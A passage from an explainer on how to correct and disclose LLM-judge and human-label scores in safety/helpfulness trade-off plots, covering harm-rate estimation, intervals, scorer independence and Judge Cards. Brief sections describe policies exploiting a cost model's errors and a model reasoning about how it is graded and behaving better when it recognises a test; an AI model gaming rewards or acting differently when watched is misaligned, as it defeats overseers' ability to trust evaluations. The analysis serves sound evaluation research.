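People who check the flagged responses will find 82% of them harmful. Multiplying the 5% flagged rate by this precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did for jailbreaks, gives a harm rate of 4.1%. This removes the false alarms but leaves out the harmful responses the judge missed, so it is a lower bound. Putting the same labels into the prediction-powered formula would give a worse estimate. People score the flagged responses 0.18 lower than the judge on average, so the "corrected" harm rate would be 5% − 18%, or −13%.

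The standard methods assume that a response's chance of being labelled doesn't depend on the judge's verdict. If it does, the developer has to weight each label by how many responses it represents. Here that means adding the two groups in proportion:

0.05 × 82% + 0.95 × 6.5% = 10.3%

where 6.5% is the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. This works for any split of the labels, but some splits are much better than others. With 250 labels in each group, the standard error is about 1.5 points. With 40 flagged and 460 unflagged responses, it is about 1.1 points, because most of the uncertainty is about how much harm the judge missed.

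Very rare harm is hard to measure with any of these methods. If 1% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 200 will contain about two of them, too few to measure the judge's sensitivity. The usual formulas for confidence intervals also become unreliable, so an exact binomial interval from human labels is safer. If people find no harm in 300 random responses, for example, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Harder prompts would give more information, but only about the harm rate on those prompts.

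### When people make the judge's mistakes

All these corrections estimate how the raters would have labeled every response. If the raters make the same errors as the judge, the difference between their labels and its scores is zero, so the correction leaves those errors in place.

Suppose 10% of a policy's responses are harmful, but both the judge and the raters miss four in ten of those because they accept a plausible false claim about a drug. The corrected harm rate will be about 6%, and more labels will only narrow the interval around 6%.

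Experts can check for such errors by relabelling a random sample of the raters' work. Dorner and colleagues note that their results also cover crowdworkers, so a developer can use the crowd as the cheap scorer and the experts as the reference. The same limit applies, so if the crowd makes at least as many mistakes as the policy, its labels can at most double the value of the experts' labels.

Correcting a plot with human labels also makes each axis follow the raters' definition of what it measures. In the SafeDPO study, correcting the automatic helpfulness scores would therefore have lowered the helpfulness scores of the safer policies.

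### Placing and comparing the corrected points

Each corrected point needs an uncertainty range on both axes. Error bars of 1.96 standard errors cover each coordinate 95% of the time, but both at once only about 90% of the time if the errors are independent. Bars of 2.24 standard errors form a rectangle that covers both at least 95% of the time. If the same people rated the same responses on both axes, the errors may be correlated, in which case a tilted ellipse would describe the uncertainty more accurately.

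Intervals based only on the judge's raw scores are much too narrow, because they reflect the number of responses but not the judge's bias. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, such intervals contained the reference value in none of 50 runs, while intervals that also accounted for the calibration contained it about 95% of the time.

To decide whether one policy beats another, a developer should look at the difference between them on each axis, not at whether their error bars overlap. For example, two hypothetical policies might each have a standard error of 0.014 for helpfulness and 1.2 points for harmlessness.

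| | Helpfulness | Share harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 0.62 | 89.7% |
| Policy Y | 0.66 | 92.0% |
| Y's lead | 0.04 | 2.3 points |
| Lower limit of the lead, separate prompts | 0.007 | −0.5 points |
| Lower limit of the lead, same prompts | 0.017 | 0.3 points |

The lower limits are one-sided 95% bounds, 1.645 standard errors below the lead. If people labelled responses to different prompts for each policy, the labels clearly show that Y is more helpful, but it may be slightly more harmful. If they labelled both policies' responses to the same prompts, some of the error is shared and cancels out. The last row assumes the errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is enough to show that Y is better on both axes. Testing each axis at the 5% level is sufficient because the claim requires both tests to succeed.

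Often one policy is clearly better on one axis and about equal on the other. No sample can prove that two policies are exactly equal, so the developer should decide beforehand what loss would be too small to matter, such as half a percentage point of harmlessness. The developer can then test whether the data rule out a larger loss. LLM judges help least in these close comparisons. Xu, Gaur and colleagues found in *The Progress Illusion* that the judges' correlations with human judgments were low when the compared systems performed similarly.

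Comparing more policies makes a false winner more likely. Eight policies allow 56 claims that one beats another, and dividing the 5% error rate among them raises the required lead from about 1.6 standard errors to 3.1. Another approach is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample of prompts from the existing ones, with replacement, and recalculates every corrected score and the frontier. If a policy is on the frontier in only 60% of the resamples, the evidence that it belongs there is weak. Each resample has to keep all the responses to a prompt together and recalculate the correction, or the results will look more stable than they are.

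Some developers only need to know whether harm is below a fixed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a maximum share of responses the judge can flag, then lowers the maximum to allow for uncertainty about the judge. For the policy after training, a limit of 20% harmful responses corresponds to 8.8% flagged, or 6.4% after the allowance if people label 500 responses. The judge flagged 5% of the policy's responses, so the policy passes.

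In a test with Alpaca-7B on Safe RLHF data, this method approved acceptable policies more often than human labels alone when the judge was good, but prediction-powered inference usually did better. Feng and colleagues also warn against choosing the judge with the same labels that later correct it, because the chosen judge will have matched those labels partly by chance.

Readers can check a correction only if the paper describes it. Fiedler recommends that authors state their correction method, the number of labels they collected, and whether the policies shared those labels. They should also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each policy, with intervals, and the difference in J between policies. When J is low or differs greatly between policies, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

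## Which evaluators do papers and laboratories use today?

In 2026, researchers still drew safety trade-off plots from uncorrected automatic scores, often using the cost model the Safe RLHF project released. These plots are more or less informative depending on how the scorer relates to each plotted policy's training.

### One cost model, three relations to training

The same scorer can be held out for one policy and used to train another. Peng and colleagues trained policies against the released cost model and then used it for their main safety scores. Basu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *SEDATE*, use the same cost model to evaluate a method that involves no training. They call the cost model independent, which is accurate in the sense that their method was not trained against it.

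The policies in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* fall between those trained against the cost model and those trained on neither the cost model nor its data. The paper trains them directly on the Safe RLHF preference pairs, which were also used to train the cost model. Suppose the crowdworkers were too lenient towards bad advice that came with a disclaimer, and the fitted cost model, by chance, underrates the harm in numbered lists. A policy trained against the cost model by reinforcement learning can exploit both errors. A policy trained on the pairs can learn to add disclaimers, but it never receives the cost model's scores, so it can't learn to exploit the error on numbered lists. There is no particular reason to expect a policy trained on neither to learn either habit.

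A paper can correctly state that a cost model took no part in training, even if the policy was indirectly shaped by the same data as the cost model. For example, researchers might fit their own preference model to a public mixture of datasets that includes the Safe RLHF comparisons, then train a policy against it. The released cost model would be held out, but the biases of the crowdworkers who labeled the comparisons could still reach the policy.

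The relation between policy and scorer can also differ between points on one plot, as it did for Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. Chen and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because all three methods they compare learned from the same preference pairs. Their plots also show each model before preference training, and the trained policies have an advantage over those points because they and the scorer both learned the crowdworkers' preferences.

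### Adding a second judge

To check their plots, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare their policy's responses with those of two rival methods. They did this for four starting models, which gave eight win rates. With equal training weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, the win rates ranged from 47% to 71%. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts in which each tie counted as half a win. With so few prompts, a win rate must reach about 61% to be clearly above chance. Only two of the eight reached that level with equal weights, and four did with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness.

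GPT-5.1 gave one overall verdict that put harmlessness first, so this check can't confirm a policy's position on either axis. The results do fit the plots in one respect. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the new method scored slightly lower than its rivals on harmlessness and much higher on helpfulness. A judge that puts harmlessness first should favour the new method less in that case, and the method's win rates with one of the Gemma models fell to 46% and 48%.

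Basu and colleagues used more kinds of evidence. Their method monitors neurons that are more active on aggressive text than on harmless text. When the activity gets too high, the method weakens those neurons and pushes the model's internal state towards its state on harmless text. If the activity stays high, the method abandons the response and returns a fixed refusal.

Their main measure is the change in cost divided by the length of the response. They say this stops the score from depending on length, but it can create that dependence, because the cost model gives one number to a whole response. A refusal of 20 tokens with a cost of −10 scores −0.5 per token, while a safe answer of 200 tokens with the same cost scores −0.05. A method that produces more short refusals would therefore look much safer on this measure, even with a held-out cost model.

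The evaluation of SEDATE also used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which compared SEDATE with a prompt that tells the model to answer safely. People then compared the same two methods on 70 prompts, ten in each of seven languages. They rated SEDATE at least as safe on 76% of the prompts and at least as coherent on 66%. These figures combine wins with ties, so they don't show which method won more often. For example, 15 wins, 38 ties and 17 losses for SEDATE would also give a safety figure of 76%.

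The cost model also influenced the human study, because Basu and colleagues used its scores to choose the safety prompt as the strongest rival to SEDATE. But on the model used in the human study, a version of Llama without instruction training, another rival called Soteria scored better. Averaged over the seven languages, Soteria lowered the mean cost per token by 0.037 and the safety prompt by 0.019. SEDATE lowered it by 0.20, so it might well have beaten Soteria in the human study too, but people didn't compare the two.

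The researchers measured usefulness mainly with standard tests that have reference answers. Scores for mathematics, inference and question answering changed by at most 0.23 points. News summaries lost up to 7.6 points on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, because articles about violence can activate the same neurons. Such tests don't need a helpfulness judge, but most contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, where excessive caution is most likely.

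### Swapping the judges

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* uses one judge's scores to train a policy and another judge to evaluate it. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini each scored 3,888 records of AI agents carrying out tasks, and each judge's scores produced separate training sets. A policy trained on one judge's preferences was scored only by the other, on tasks outside the training data. The plotted points average the results from both pairings of training judge and scoring judge.

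A trick that fools only GPT-5 mini doesn't raise a policy's scores in this design, because Qwen scores the policies that had a chance to learn it. A trick that fools both judges would still raise them. Both judges were also among the 27 models whose records supplied the training examples, so a policy could learn from records Qwen had written and then be scored by Qwen. Qwen gave its own records higher helpfulness scores than any other model's records, which may be deserved but could also reflect a preference for its own style.

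The study also addressed the overlap between the helpfulness and safety axes. Under the original instructions for judging helpfulness, being helpful in effect meant completing the task safely. After the researcher removed every reference to safety from those instructions, the two scores had almost no correlation in the training data (R² = 0.01). In the SafeDPO study, by contrast, GPT-4's helpfulness grades largely followed its safety grades.

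The table compares these papers with three earlier cases.

| Study | Scorer for the main results | Relation to the policies' training | Other automatic scorers | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touvron and colleagues (Llama 2) | Meta's reward models | Supplied the reward | GPT-4 | Comparison with ChatGPT on helpfulness |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Reward and cost models | Supplied the reward and cost | GPT-4, on 100 prompts | None |
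| Kim and colleagues (SafeDPO) | Safe RLHF unified models | Learned from the same project's data | GPT-4 | Three of eight policies |
| Chen and colleagues | Safe RLHF unified models | Learned from the same project's data | GPT-5.1, one overall verdict | None |
| *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* | Qwen 3 32B or GPT-5 mini | The other judge supplied the preferences | None for the same policy | None in the plotted scores |
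| Basu and colleagues | Safe RLHF cost model | No training | Llama Guard 3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash | 70 pairs of responses |

### Laboratory practice

AI companies have used several of these arrangements, including crowdworkers at Anthropic, Meta's own reward models and a reasoning model at OpenAI.

OpenAI's *evaluations hub*, a web page of safety results, describes an automatic grader that checks whether a response is unsafe under OpenAI's policies and its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The grader also checks whether the model complied with a benign request. OpenAI runs both checks on a standard set of prompts and on a harder set, which it built to measure further progress.

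These two checks could supply the axes of a trade-off plot. The first measures harm by the company's own rules, so revising those rules could change a model's score even if the model stayed the same. The second covers only benign requests, so it avoids the dispute over whether helping with a crime counts as helpful, but it doesn't measure how good the answer is.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, OpenAI revised its section on alignment. OpenAI clarified which evaluations it had built after training and explained how a honeypot evaluation, which gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave, relates to training. It also added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

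If a test is written after training, the model can't have trained on its prompts. But the developer can still score the responses with a judge that supplied the reward, so the grader isn't necessarily independent. A plot therefore needs separate statements about whether the model trained on the prompts and whether the scorer supplied the reward.

The card also has a section on what OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. A second scorer may not reveal this problem, because if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, every scorer receives the same unusually good responses. Even perfectly accurate scores would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

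Developers can also be wrong about which signals they used in training. Google, for example, accidentally penalized written reasoning. A developer's claim that it kept a signal out of training is therefore more convincing if it has checked the training code and data.

### The Judge Card

Weng and colleagues proposed a standard form for describing a judge, the Judge Card, in May 2026. It summarises how the judge reacts when someone rewrites its rules, using three quantities:

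- E is the share of verdicts that change when the new wording keeps the meaning, minus the share that change when the judge simply runs again.
- D is the share of changes that go from unsafe to safe when the rules become more lenient.
- U is the share of all changed verdicts that occur on clear-cut cases when the wording keeps the meaning.

The card combines them into one score, treating a negative E as zero and any negative total as zero:

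score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × E + 0.3 × (1 − D) + 0.3 × U)

GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70, with E at 0.011, D at 0.992 and U at 0.18. The lowest possible score for Gemini 3 Flash was 0.03, if every unreadable verdict counts as a change. Weng and colleagues describe this as a more than 20-fold difference, but its size depends heavily on the multiplier of 5, which they chose so that the worst result would be near zero. With a multiplier of 1, the scores would be 0.94 and 0.81.

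Another problem is that U depends on where the changes occur, not on how common they are. A judge that changed 3 verdicts in 1,000 would lose as much for U as one that changed 300, if the same share of those changes fell on clear-cut cases. GPT-5.6-sol lost nothing for E or D, but its U of 0.31 lowered its score to 0.54, which is labeled "fragile" on the card. The separate quantities are more useful than the total, and Weng and colleagues publish both.

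The results also apply only to the rules and judge version tested. Under a second set of rules, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 0.28 to 0.66 and GPT-5.4-mini fell from 0.70 to 0.64, which put DeepSeek ahead. When the researchers later repeated the test with the original rules, DeepSeek scored 0.48. They note that the provider may have changed the model. The card therefore also records the model version, the date, the number of repeated runs, the output format and the method for reading verdicts from the judge's output.

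A benchmark can reuse a Judge Card as long as the judge and its rules stay the same. Each plot still needs its own description of the judge's relation to training, because that relation depends on the policies.

### What a plot should disclose

Each item in the table below would help readers detect a failure that researchers have already observed.

| Disclosure | Observed failure |
|---|---|
| Name and exact version of each scorer | Safe RLHF's large lead in helpfulness disappeared when Kim and colleagues changed to another version of the project's reward model. |
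| Each policy's link to the scorer, including shared data and checkpoint selection | In rubric training, a weak grader's score kept rising after the held-out panel's score had started to fall. |
| Test prompts, and the instructions for judges and raters | Kim's annotators reversed the automatic ranking on helpfulness, partly because they used a different definition. |
| The cut-off between safe and unsafe, with both the mean and the share | One Llama policy had a mean cost well on the unsafe side, although the cost model classed most of its responses as safe. |
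| Agreement with people, separately for each policy | Fiedler's judge was much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's and ranked the better model lower. |
| The same responses under a second scorer | Mahmoud's panel preferred the trained policy when it used the rubric and the starting model when it didn't. |

Reports of a scorer's agreement with humans should give the number of labels, the share of harmful responses the scorer caught, and the share of harmless ones it flagged. A second scorer should differ from the first in its training data or instructions.

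All of this can fit under a plot. An invented example might read:

> Both axes show mean scores from version 2 of the public reward and cost models on 1,000 test prompts, which are listed in the appendix. Higher is better on both axes, and a cost below zero counts as safe. Policies A and B were trained against version 1 of both models, and C was trained on the same preference pairs. Human raters chose the checkpoints using separate prompts. In random samples of 500 responses per policy, the cost model flagged 81% of harmful responses from A, 62% from B and 70% from C. It also flagged 4%, 2% and 3% of harmless responses, respectively. The appendix gives the share of safe responses and repeats the plot with a judge from another developer.

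This note would show readers that the cost model misses more of B's harm than of A's, so a small safety lead for B might not be real.

Human labels are expensive to collect, but most of these disclosures take almost no work because researchers already have the information. Chen and colleagues, for example, name the exact reward and cost models, explain that they reversed the sign of the cost, and identify the source of their judge's instructions.

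Authors who can't afford those labels can help others collect them by releasing the policies or their responses. Chen and colleagues released only the trained models they found to be safe, to avoid misuse. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from rescoring the least safe policies on the frontier. Giving qualified researchers access to the stored responses would allow at least some of that checking without releasing the models.
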